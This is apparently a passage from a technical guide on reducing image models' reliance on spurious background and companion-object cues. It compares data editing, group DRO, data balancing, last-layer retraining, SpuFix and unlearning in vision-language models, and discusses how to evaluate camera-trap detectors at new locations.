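Choosing only pictures that seem to fool the current model raises the share wrongly labelled as empty, because the model is more likely to report an object when it is there. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unlabelled field pictures, 50 of them (5%) with sheep, and the model reports sheep in 45 of those 50 and in 95 of the 950 empty ones. The developer would collect 140 pictures as apparent false detections, but 45 of them (32%) would really show sheep. Someone therefore has to look at each picture before it enters the training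 set as empty.

Removing the labelled object isn't enough if the picture contains another of the same kind. When Xiao and colleagues made background-only versions of ImageNet pictures, some still showed a dog because the original had two and only one had a bounding box. They removed such pictures by hand from the test set, but not from the training set.

### Training on random backgrounds

A developer can change the backgrounds of existing pictures instead of collecting new scenes. Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on different versions of ImageNet-9, including Mixed-Rand, which has random backgrounds. The table gives each model's accuracy.

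| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |

Training on Mixed-Rand instead of the original pictures raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or about 18 according to its full results. The background gap fell from 20.2 points to almost zero. This worked better than the other remedies the researchers tried, which included using more pictures and narrower classes. When they covered the object with copied scenery, the model trained on Mixed-Rand was right 14.6% of the time, close to the 11% expected from guessing, while the model trained on the original pictures was right 40.5%.

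This training also lowered accuracy on the original pictures from 86.0% to 73.2%. The model trained on Mixed-Same, where the background still indicates the class, scored almost as badly (75.0%), so about 11 of the 13 points seem to come from training on cut-outs instead of natural photographs, and only the rest from losing the background's information. Training on a mix of original and randomised pictures might recover much of the lost accuracy, but it would also bring back some of the link between object and background.

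The backgrounds also have to be random. In the Mixed-Next dataset, each class of object is always paired with backgrounds from one other class, so dogs might always appear in bird scenery. The model trained on it learned these new pairings in place of the old ones, scoring 78.1% on images with the same pairings but only 52.3% on the original images.

### Pasting objects into new scenes

Pasting can also make a detector worse at its normal task. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, trained YOLOv8n to recognise rubbish that people hold up to a camera on a campus bin. They had 86 real training photographs and 100 pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds, from which they made further versions. They trained a model four times under each main setting, with different random starting points, and tested every model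 on the same 31 real photographs.

| Training pictures | Mean mAP@50 | Range of plausible means over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 0.691 | 0.665–0.722 |
| With objects on plain backgrounds | 0.680 | 0.644–0.724 |
| With objects pasted into new scenes | 0.560 | 0.499–0.619 |
| With all 695 added pictures | 0.487 | 0.438–0.537 |

The plain-background and pasted-scene sets were about the same size, so the number of added pictures can't explain the difference between them. One possible explanation is that every real photograph showed a hand holding the object, while the pasted objects had none. The researchers tested this by adding cut-out hands and forearms to the pasted pictures. Accuracy rose by 0.034 on average, but the results varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero or negative. The hands also covered parts of the objects and added new edges,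 so adding them did more than restore the missing context. The researchers discarded the results of a first attempt, in which two of the cut-outs came from test photographs, and repeated the experiment.

This is a very small study, with only two photographs of glass in the test set. The 695 added pictures show only about 100 different objects, such as bottles and cans. The test photographs show the usual campus setting, so the study doesn't test whether pasting made the detector more reliable in unfamiliar places.

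When developers paste objects into new scenes, the aim of improving average accuracy can conflict with the aim of weakening the link between an object and its usual background. According to Behbahani and colleagues, earlier work on detectors found that pasting objects without regard to the new scene could erase the expected benefit. Pasting sheep only into plausible scenes, such as fields, may improve average accuracy, but it keeps the link between sheep and grass. A developer who wants to weaken that link has to accept some implausible pictures. Real photographs of sheep in barns, on roads and in snow would avoid the problem, if they are available.

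### Erasing objects

Instead of pasting an object into new surroundings, researchers can erase it from its usual ones. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed objects from COCO pictures and trained a network to fill the holes, a process called inpainting. Each edited picture keeps all its labels except the one for the erased object. Erasing the monitor from a picture of a desk therefore lets the classifier train on a keyboard without a monitor, and erasing the keyboard does the reverse.

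They used these edits both to train a classifier and to test it. For a picture of a keyboard, one edited version lacked the keyboard, and each of the others kept it but lacked one companion object. A reliable classifier should give every version with the keyboard at least as high a "keyboard" score as the version without it. The ordinary classifier failed this test 34% of the time.

Shetty and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added pictures with one randomly chosen object erased. The second also added a penalty to the loss whenever the scores were in the wrong order:

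penalty = max(0, score without the object − lowest score with the object but without one companion)

If the "keyboard" score is 2.6 when only the monitor remains and 2.0 when only the keyboard remains, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero when the keyboard picture scores at least as high as the monitor picture. The accuracy figures in the table are mean average precision.

| Training | All COCO test pictures | COCO pictures with one object | Unusual scenes | Failures on edited pictures |
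|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Random erasures added | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 32% |
| Erasures and penalty | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 25% |

The unusual scenes are 1,071 real photographs from a dataset called UnRel. Both remedies improved accuracy on them without lowering it on ordinary COCO pictures, unlike training on Mixed-Rand alone. The penalty helped most on edited pictures, but random erasures alone did better on real ones, so some of the penalty's benefit may be specific to edited pictures. But when the researchers trained only on pictures with at least two objects, the version with the penalty did slightly better on UnRel, at 0.51 compared with 0.49.

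Erasing the sheep from all 90 pictures in the pasture dataset would produce 90 pictures of empty fields that match the originals in camera, light and scenery. A model could not use the scenery to tell the two pictures in a pair apart, but it could learn to look for the smeared grass left by the repair, because only the pictures without sheep would have it. The developer can prevent this by also erasing and refilling a patch of plain grass in the pictures that keep their sheep. Shetty and colleagues' method partly does this already, since pictures that still contain a keyboard often have a repaired patch where another object was erased.

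Shetty and colleagues erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because with larger objects the network would have to fill in most of the scene. They also did not erase backgrounds such as fields and sky, so their method can produce a picture of a keyboard without a monitor, but not one of a sheep without grass.

### Generated images

An image generator can produce a whole empty scene, with no patch where an object was removed. It could also place every object in every setting, as the 2025 benchmark *Concept Regions Matter* does to test classifiers. But a generator trained on photographs with few empty bird feeders may add a bird when asked for a feeder alone.

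Augustin and colleagues used generated pictures only in their search, and fine-tuned PaliGemma on real ones. This is slower than training on generated pictures, but it avoids teaching the model what generated scenery looks like. The gains on DASH-B therefore don't show that generated training images work. The losses in the campus waste study aren't clear evidence against them either, because Behbahani and colleagues could not establish who had made the original object pictures or how.

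Generators can also damage parts of an image that should stay unchanged, as may have happened when Xu and colleagues replaced companion objects. A developer who trains a model on generated scenes should test it on real photographs of empty scenes. Otherwise, a model that has learned to associate generated grass with the answer "no sheep" could pass the test and still report sheep in a photograph of an empty field.

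## Changing the training method or the trained model

A developer who can't collect or edit enough pictures can change how the model learns from the existing ones, or alter the model after training. Most of these methods need some information about which cue is spurious. If grass appears in every picture with sheep and in no others, no training method can determine whether the label refers to the sheep or the grass. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a more general result, that the training data alone cannot determine which features will remain reliable when conditions change.

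### Waterbirds and its worst group

Many researchers test these methods on the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, oceans or lakes. The model has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images for each combination of bird type and background.

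| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Some later papers assign these counts to different groups, but only the assignment given here matches Sagawa and colleagues' statement that the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures correctly, or 95%. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on land and half on water, so there are enough unusual pictures to measure accuracy on each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average.

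A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss over all the training pictures, labelled every training picture correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%.

If the target object is a waterbird, a model that calls a landbird on water a waterbird has detected an absent object. If it calls a waterbird on land a landbird, it has missed the object. But every picture in the Waterbirds dataset contains a bird, so a good score doesn't show that a model will correctly find no bird in a picture of an empty lake.

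### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst:

loss to minimise = largest of the groups' average losses

A model can't reduce this loss by improving on the 3,498 landbirds on land if the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest loss. The method needs a background label for every training picture, but not for the pictures that users give the finished model.

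Switching abruptly from one worst group to another can make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight and changes it gradually. For each training example, the algorithm first updates the weight of the example's group:

new weight = old weight × e^(step size × loss)

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and changes the network in proportion to the weight of the example's group. Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, the step size is 0.1, and the loss stays at 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for the other groups. After 20 updates per group, waterbirds on land have 86% of the total weight. In real training, their loss would fall as the network learned them, and weight would move to whichever group then had the highest loss. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the training time.

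The new objective has little effect if the network can memorise the training set. Once the network has memorised all 56 waterbirds on land, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the algorithm has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One version penalised large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual, and another stopped training after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

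| Regularisation | Ordinary, training set | Ordinary, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse. A model that can't memorise the exceptions can still keep its average loss low by getting them wrong, as the gradient calculations for grass and sheep would suggest. With group DRO, the model has to fit the exceptions without memorising them, which it can do with a cue that also works on new pictures, such as the bird itself. Group DRO helped on Waterbirds even with the usual regularisation, but in a test on hair colour in photographs of faces it had no effect without a stronger penalty or early stopping.

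Models also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test on small groups. To allow for this, the researchers added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of pictures in the group. With *C* = 2, which worked best, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

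The group labels don't have to be perfect. In the hair-colour test, where the spurious cue was the person's gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as whether the person wore glasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, but ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%.

### Simple balancing

A simpler remedy is to show the model pictures from each group equally often. Reweighting does this by sampling pictures from small groups more often. Subsampling discards pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. In the original pasture dataset, subsampling would leave 10 pictures of fields with sheep and 10 of fields without.

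*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods with group DRO. The table shows its worst-group accuracy results on Waterbirds alongside those of Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 85.5% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Subsampling | Not tested | 89.1% |
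| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% |

The two studies' results differ most for ordinary training. Group DRO improves on it by 27.7 points in one study and 1.6 in the other. Both studies used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and both chose training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of labelled pictures. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method, which probably explains much of the difference. A reported gain on Waterbirds therefore means little unless the reader knows how carefully the researchers tuned ordinary training.

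Idrissi and colleagues' results on Waterbirds are too close to rank the methods that use group labels. Group DRO's accuracy there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. But group DRO was clearly the best method in a test on pairs of sentences, so balancing the data isn't always enough. Subsampling was about seven times as fast per pass as group DRO, averaged over four datasets, because it trains on much less data. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first.

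Group labels mattered most for choosing the final model. Choosing models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy over the four datasets by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one on a dataset that repeats many times the examples the first model got wrong. It needs no group labels for training, but it still needs them to choose the final model. Its score of 85.6% on Waterbirds required a validation set with group labels.

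Waterbirds makes this choice easier than it would be in practice, because its creators could make as many unusual pictures for the validation set as they wanted. If that set had the same mix as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, and one more error would change the accuracy measured on them by about seven percentage points.

None of these methods can give weight to a group with no pictures, so if the training set has no pictures of empty feeders, the developer has to collect some. If it has only four, reweighting will show the model those four repeatedly, and the model may memorise them.

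### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that a network often learns good features for the object but gives the background features too much weight in its last layer, which computes the class scores.

To test this, they trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions (birds on unusual backgrounds). They then tested each network on birds with their new backgrounds and on similar pictures with a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

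| Training pictures | Test on land and water | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% exceptions | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% exceptions | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| No exceptions | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds did very badly when the two didn't match, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It must therefore have had useful features for the birds. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which has many animal classes, so some of those features may have come from there rather than from Waterbirds.

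The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like those in Shah and colleagues' experiments, with a simple digit above a more complicated object. Even when a network's answers followed the digit, a new last layer could usually identify the object from the network's features. The main exception was when the object was a car or truck and the digit always matched the label. A network can therefore learn both a shortcut and the object, but a shortcut that always works in training can still keep it from learning a difficult object well.

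The repair, called deep feature reweighting, follows from this result:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Collect a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each combination of object and background.
3. Pass these pictures through the network, save the features and discard the old last layer.
4. Train a new last layer on the saved features, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

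For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced pictures from the validation set, repeated the last step with ten random balanced subsets, and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. That is close to the result of Wang and Lu's correction, which also needs an outline of the background in every new picture.

The same approach worked on ImageNet-9. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on a mixture of original and Mixed-Rand pictures. The model became more accurate on random backgrounds and kept most of its accuracy on original pictures. Xiao and colleagues' models lost about 13 points of accuracy on original pictures when trained only on Mixed-Rand, so retraining one layer on a mixture may avoid much of that loss.

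A developer could use this method for empty feeders by including photos of them in the small balanced set, labeled "no bird". This can work only if the earlier layers already distinguish a feeder with a bird from one without. The features also still contain information about the feeder, which the new last layer can use again if that set has some other imbalance. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

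### Separating an object from its companions

When the spurious cue is another labelled object, the existing labels show which pictures contain both objects and which contain only one. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) uses these labels to train a network so that its features for an object no longer vary with its features for the object that usually appears with it. The paper reports that two versions of this method improve recognition of objects without their usual companions and maintain overall performance.

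A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), gives less reason for confidence. It compares its results with the original ones for the feature-split version on animal attributes, such as long legs. The table shows mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over 16 pairs of attributes.

| Results | Companion absent, standard | Companion absent, feature-split | Companion present, standard | Companion present, feature-split |
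|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0 | 22.6 | 72.3 | 71.6 |
| Replication | 21.1 | 20.8 | 68.5 | 68.6 |

In the original results, two pairs account for the whole average gain. On images without the usual companion attribute, the score for long legs rose from 18.5 to 29.1 and the score for living in trees rose from 36.5 to 55.0. In the replication, both scores fell slightly. The replication covers only one of the two versions on one kind of data, so separating features may still work in other cases, but the results are a reason to test it before relying on it.

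The scores are much lower when the companion is absent, but only partly because the network depends on the companion. Average precision also tends to be lower when fewer test pictures contain the attribute, and attributes rarely appear without their usual companions.

### Subtracting a cue from the score

SpuFix changes a finished classifier without any retraining. Neuhaus and colleagues had already split each class score into components and marked the ones that responded to a spurious cue. SpuFix subtracts those components whenever they raise the score:

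new score = old score − sum of max(α, 0) over the spurious components

In the earlier example of a photograph of a feeder, the feeder component added 9.8 to the "hummingbird" score and the other component added 0.2. SpuFix would remove the 9.8. If the feeder component were negative, SpuFix would leave the score unchanged.

The components belong to one network, a robust ResNet-50. To correct another classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues look for a direction in its last-layer features along which values rise and fall with α across the class's training pictures. They then remove the positive contribution along that direction. The only labels this needs are the original list of spurious components. The table shows the effect on ImageNet accuracy and on the mean AUC for Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is a perfect score.

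| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k first | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The robust ResNet-50 improved most, but the test favours it because the researchers used this network's α values to find the photographs for Spurious ImageNet, and SpuFix subtracts those same values. The gains for the other classifiers, at most 0.025 in this table, are a better guide to what a developer can expect from an ordinary model.

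A higher AUC doesn't guarantee fewer false detections, because SpuFix may lower the "hummingbird" score for a feeder without lowering it enough for another class to score higher. The subtraction also applies when a hummingbird is present, so the model could miss a blurred bird at a feeder that it would otherwise have recognised. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the robust model's small drop in accuracy partly desirable, because cropping has removed the object from some ImageNet test pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam", and a classifier can get those right only by using the surroundings.

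### Unlearning in vision-language models

For vision-language models, prompting reduced some false detections but often made the models miss more objects. Decoding methods, which adjust word probabilities as the model writes its answer, also leave the learned association in place. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PURGE, a method meant to weaken the association itself. PURGE divides pictures into two sets and trains the model to keep its answers on one (the retain set) and give up its answers on the other (the forget set).

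The researchers tried three ways to divide the pictures.

| Version | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D | Objects without their backgrounds | Backgrounds without their objects |
| PURGE-H | Pictures the model answered correctly | Pictures the model answered wrongly |
| PURGE-M | Object present, usual cue absent | Usual cue present, object absent |

PURGE-M usually did best. It finds cues with *SpurLens*, which relies on the detector OWLv2. For boats and water, it would train the model to keep answering "yes" when an image shows a boat on land and to unlearn answering "yes" when an image shows water without a boat.

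The simplest way to make a model forget an answer is to reverse ordinary training and keep lowering the answer's probability, but this can damage the rest of the model. The most successful variant, negative preference optimisation, compares the new probability with the original model's:

forget loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + (new probability / original probability)^β)

The push against "yes" weakens as the probability of "yes" falls below its original value. With the researchers' β of 0.1, the push still has 77% of its initial strength when "yes" has become 100 times less likely. A second term in the loss rewards correct answers on the retain set.

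The researchers trained each model for five passes on about 8,000 retain examples and 8,000 forget examples from COCO's training pictures. They trained small added weights in the language model and, in two of the three models, the part that connects it to the vision encoder. They left the vision encoder unchanged. They tested the models on separate pictures in four groups, with the object and the cue each present or absent.

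| Model | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 77.5% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 82.9% | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 77.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% |

These are large gains, but about 40% of the answers in the worst group are still wrong. In a breakdown of training pictures, the worst group was pictures with the cue but not the object. LLaVA's accuracy on these rose from 32% to 59%, so it still reported the absent object in 41% of them. Its recognition of objects without their usual cue also rose, from 52% to 77%, so it didn't reduce false detections merely by answering "no" more often.

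The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object also fell, from 41.2% to 11.3%, although shorter captions would lower this figure too. New errors were rare on three question sets. On the largest two, with 4,000 questions each, at most 14 answers changed from right to wrong.

Some baselines are surprisingly weak. On POPE's questions about random objects, the original LLaVA recognised only 54.5% of the objects present and reported about 20% of those absent. Other vision-language models report fewer than 10% of the absent objects POPE asks about. A problem with the question format or the scoring could have lowered the baseline and exaggerated the gain. The paper also gives two different scores for the treated LLaVA on the same benchmark of misleading cues, 71.9% and 78.3%.

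On Waterbirds, the researchers applied PURGE to CLIP with a ResNet-50 vision encoder and got a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary training and 73.7% for group DRO. Group DRO had reached 91.4% with Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, so results for one network may not carry over to another.

The method depends on the accuracy of the detectors and object outlines used to sort the pictures. If OWLv2 misses the water around a boat, the picture enters the retain set as a boat without water, and training rewards the model for a "yes" that the water may have prompted. The researchers also expect weaker results when an object and its background are hard to separate. They mention another approach from 2025, Causal-LLaVA, which tries to separate objects from context inside the model, as *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* did for classifiers.

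### What each method needs

The gains in this table come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Data needed | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Background labels | Waterbirds worst group, 85.5% to 89.1% | Discards 95% of the pictures |
| Group DRO | Background labels | Waterbirds worst group, 63.7% to 91.4% | 3.5 points of average accuracy, careful regularisation |
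| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Waterbirds worst group, 74.9% to 92.9% | 3.9 points of average accuracy |
| Feature separation | Labels for companions | About 1.6 points originally, none in the replication | Retraining |
| SpuFix | A checked list of spurious components | AUC up by 0.133 for the robust model, at most 0.025 for the others shown | At most 0.6 points of accuracy |
| PURGE-M | Pictures sorted by object and cue | LLaVA worst group, 32.0% to 60.1% | Training on about 16,000 examples |

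A developer with an existing classifier and a few hundred suitable pictures could start with last-layer retraining, because it is quick and leaves the original network available for comparison. Subsampling is a sensible first test when the training set already has background labels and its smallest group isn't tiny.

### When one fix strengthens another cue

All these methods act on cues that the developer, or an automatic search, has already found. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, Li and colleagues documented in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the same warning about removing known shortcuts. It adds that the usual tests check only whether a model avoids those shortcuts, not whether it has learned to use the object.

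The gradient calculation from the sheep example shows how this can happen. Suppose feeders match the label "bird" in 95% of 1,000 pictures, red flowers match it in 90%, and the two sets of exceptions are unrelated. After a model has learned to use feeders, the remaining push towards flowers is 1,000 × 0.095 × 0.8 = 76. If the developer balances the data so that feeders no longer predict birds, the model starts without that shortcut and the push towards flowers is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400. The push towards the bird itself grows by the same factor, so the model may learn to use the bird, the flowers or both. By this reasoning, group DRO, subsampling and last-layer retraining could all increase a model's reliance on flowers if their groups cover only feeders.

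Adding the second cue to the groups helps, but each added cue doubles the number of groups, so some soon have very few pictures. Two cues that are each present or absent, combined with "bird" or "no bird", make eight groups, and ten cues make 2,048. If Waterbirds had a second, unrelated cue with 5% exceptions, only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would also lack that cue. Subsampling would then leave about three pictures per group.

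Later work has only partly solved the problem. *MiMu* (2025) targets several shortcuts at once, but aims to reduce their influence rather than eliminate it. In one test, combining a strong and a weak shortcut gave results between those for each alone, perhaps because the model relied less on the strong one. According to the paper, how shortcuts interact is still unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that any collection of edited pictures, such as ones with new backgrounds, covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

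After any fix, the developer should therefore repeat the tests for every scene and companion object on the audit's list, including those the fix didn't involve. Suppose a fix for feeders lowers the rate of false "bird" answers at feeders from 40% to 5%, but raises it near red flowers from 3% to 12%. If 10% of a user's birdless pictures show feeders and another 50% show red flowers, false detections from these scenes rise from 5.5 to 6.5 per 100 birdless pictures.

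## Camera traps: choosing splits and thresholds when most pictures are empty

Suppose a wildlife group has labelled pictures from 20 camera traps and is about to install 30 more in the same hills. It wants a model that discards the empty pictures and names the animals in the rest. Each camera is fixed, so it photographs the same background thousands of times, mostly without an animal. The group has to decide which pictures to test the model on, and how confident the model must be before a detection counts.

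The choice of splits and thresholds depends on how many pictures are empty. Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from 225 camera locations in Tanzania, has 3.2 million pictures (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026, *Democratising Camera Trap AI*). Only 848,665 of them, about 27%, have an agreed species label (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026, *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*). Most of the other 73% are probably empty, although some may show animals that volunteers disagreed about. The true share of empty pictures could be even higher, because volunteers labelled each burst of pictures as a unit, and the animal may appear in only a few of them.

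The share of empty pictures varies between projects. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) puts it at about 70% for camera traps in general. It was 96% at the site of a planned wildlife bridge over a motorway in Oregon, where *GreenCrossingAI* (Boscoe, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 40,000 pictures with animals among more than a million.

### Testing at new locations

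Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest to measure the effect of a new location. They kept to one region so that the same species would appear against different backgrounds. They randomly chose nine locations for testing and one for validation. From the other ten, they used pictures taken on odd days as a second test set and those taken on even days for training and validation.

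The table compares the two test sets. The classifiers named 15 kinds of animal, and their error rates exclude empty pictures.

| Model | Measure | Locations seen in training | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole picture | Error rate | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classifier, animal cropped from a hand-drawn box | Error rate | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Detector, each picture separately | mAP@50 | 0.771 | 0.702 |
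| Detector, most confident detection in each burst | mAP@50 | 0.848 | 0.841 |

The classifiers' error rates more than doubled at new locations. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. The detectors lost much less accuracy, and almost none when scored only on the most confident detection in each burst. Detecting an animal seems to generalize to new locations better than identifying its species.

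More training pictures from the same locations helped little. Accuracy on cropped images of animals at new locations was 80.6% when the researchers trained on a quarter of the pictures from each location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. They also estimated that a model needs about 10,000 training examples of a species to recognize it as accurately at new locations as it does with 500 at familiar ones. The estimate is rough because the lines they fitted explain only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

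If the group split its pictures at random, its test results would look something like the first column, but its results at the 30 new cameras would look more like the second. It should keep all the pictures from one camera in the same set, with perhaps ten cameras for training, two for validation and eight for testing. The validation cameras must also be new to the model, because the group will use them to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold.

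Test pictures can still leak into the training set in other ways. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested a model for British wildlife on 21,640 pictures from a volunteer project and found that 1,039 of them were already in the training archive. Fergus then removed every burst that contained a duplicate, which left 20,212 pictures. The check could find only exact copies, so resized ones may remain.

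Developers often report scores on pictures from cameras that also supplied training data. The British detector released by Fergus and colleagues, for example, has an mAP@50 of 0.984 on pictures from the same pool of sites as its training set. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports a much harsher test, in which accuracy drops from 84.8% to 16.2% when a model trained on African pictures has to identify animals in American ones. That test changes the species as well as the scenery, so it's a poor guide to how accuracy would change if a camera were moved to the next valley.

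### Later pictures from the same camera

For a model that will keep working at its training locations, holding out later months is a better test than holding out other cameras. Beery and colleagues assigned odd and even days to different sets because a split at a single date brought in changes in vegetation and species. This isolated the effect of location, but it makes their results for familiar locations too optimistic as a forecast of performance in the next season.

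In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. They divided each camera's pictures into intervals of about 30 days, trained on everything up to one interval and tested on the next. They started with BioCLIP 2, which matches pictures to species names and can work without training on pictures from the site. Without that training, it was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras but only 50% to 80% accurate at another 162.

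At 20 cameras chosen to cover that range, ordinary retraining lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. Two species typically supplied about 71% of a camera's pictures, so the model had few examples of the others, and both the species and the backgrounds changed between intervals. A method that trained only a small set of added weights and adjusted for how often each species appeared reached 82.2%. The same method reached 90.4% when its training pictures came from every interval, including future ones.

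Retraining on last month's pictures therefore may not improve next month's results. Jeon and colleagues used only crops in which a detector had found an animal with confidence above 0.8, so their study doesn't measure how false detections change with the seasons.

### Finding the animal before naming it

Many current systems work in two stages. A general detector first looks for animals of any species, and if it finds none, the system discards the picture as empty. A classifier then names each animal from a cropped part of the picture. The usual detector is MegaDetector, which labels its boxes only as animal, person or vehicle. Its developers trained it on pictures from many projects, so a new project usually has to train only the classifier.

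Beery, Morris and Yang ran a detector on 4.8 million pictures from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game. Detection took less than three days on 16 machines, and the project owner estimated that reviewers could skip about 80% of the pictures as a result. That estimate doesn't measure how many animals were in the discarded pictures.

Cropping removes most of the background and preserves detail that would be lost if the whole picture were shrunk to fit the classifier. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found that classifying crops instead of whole pictures improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large dataset, with similar gains on two public ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of a species' pictures that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 averages F1 over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

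Crops only partly solve the problem of new locations. In the results from the American Southwest, they halved the errors at new locations, but errors were still more than twice as common there as at familiar ones. A crop still includes some scenery around the animal, and the lighting and camera angle still change between locations.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compares a two-stage model for African wildlife with the global two-stage model SpeciesNet and two YOLO detectors, which find and name animals in a single step. It tests them on about 31,000 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from the African wildlife model's training sites.

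| Model | Found an animal | Named the right species |
|---|---|---|
| Regional, two stages | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet, two stages | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x, regional, one stage | 76.6% | 55.6% |
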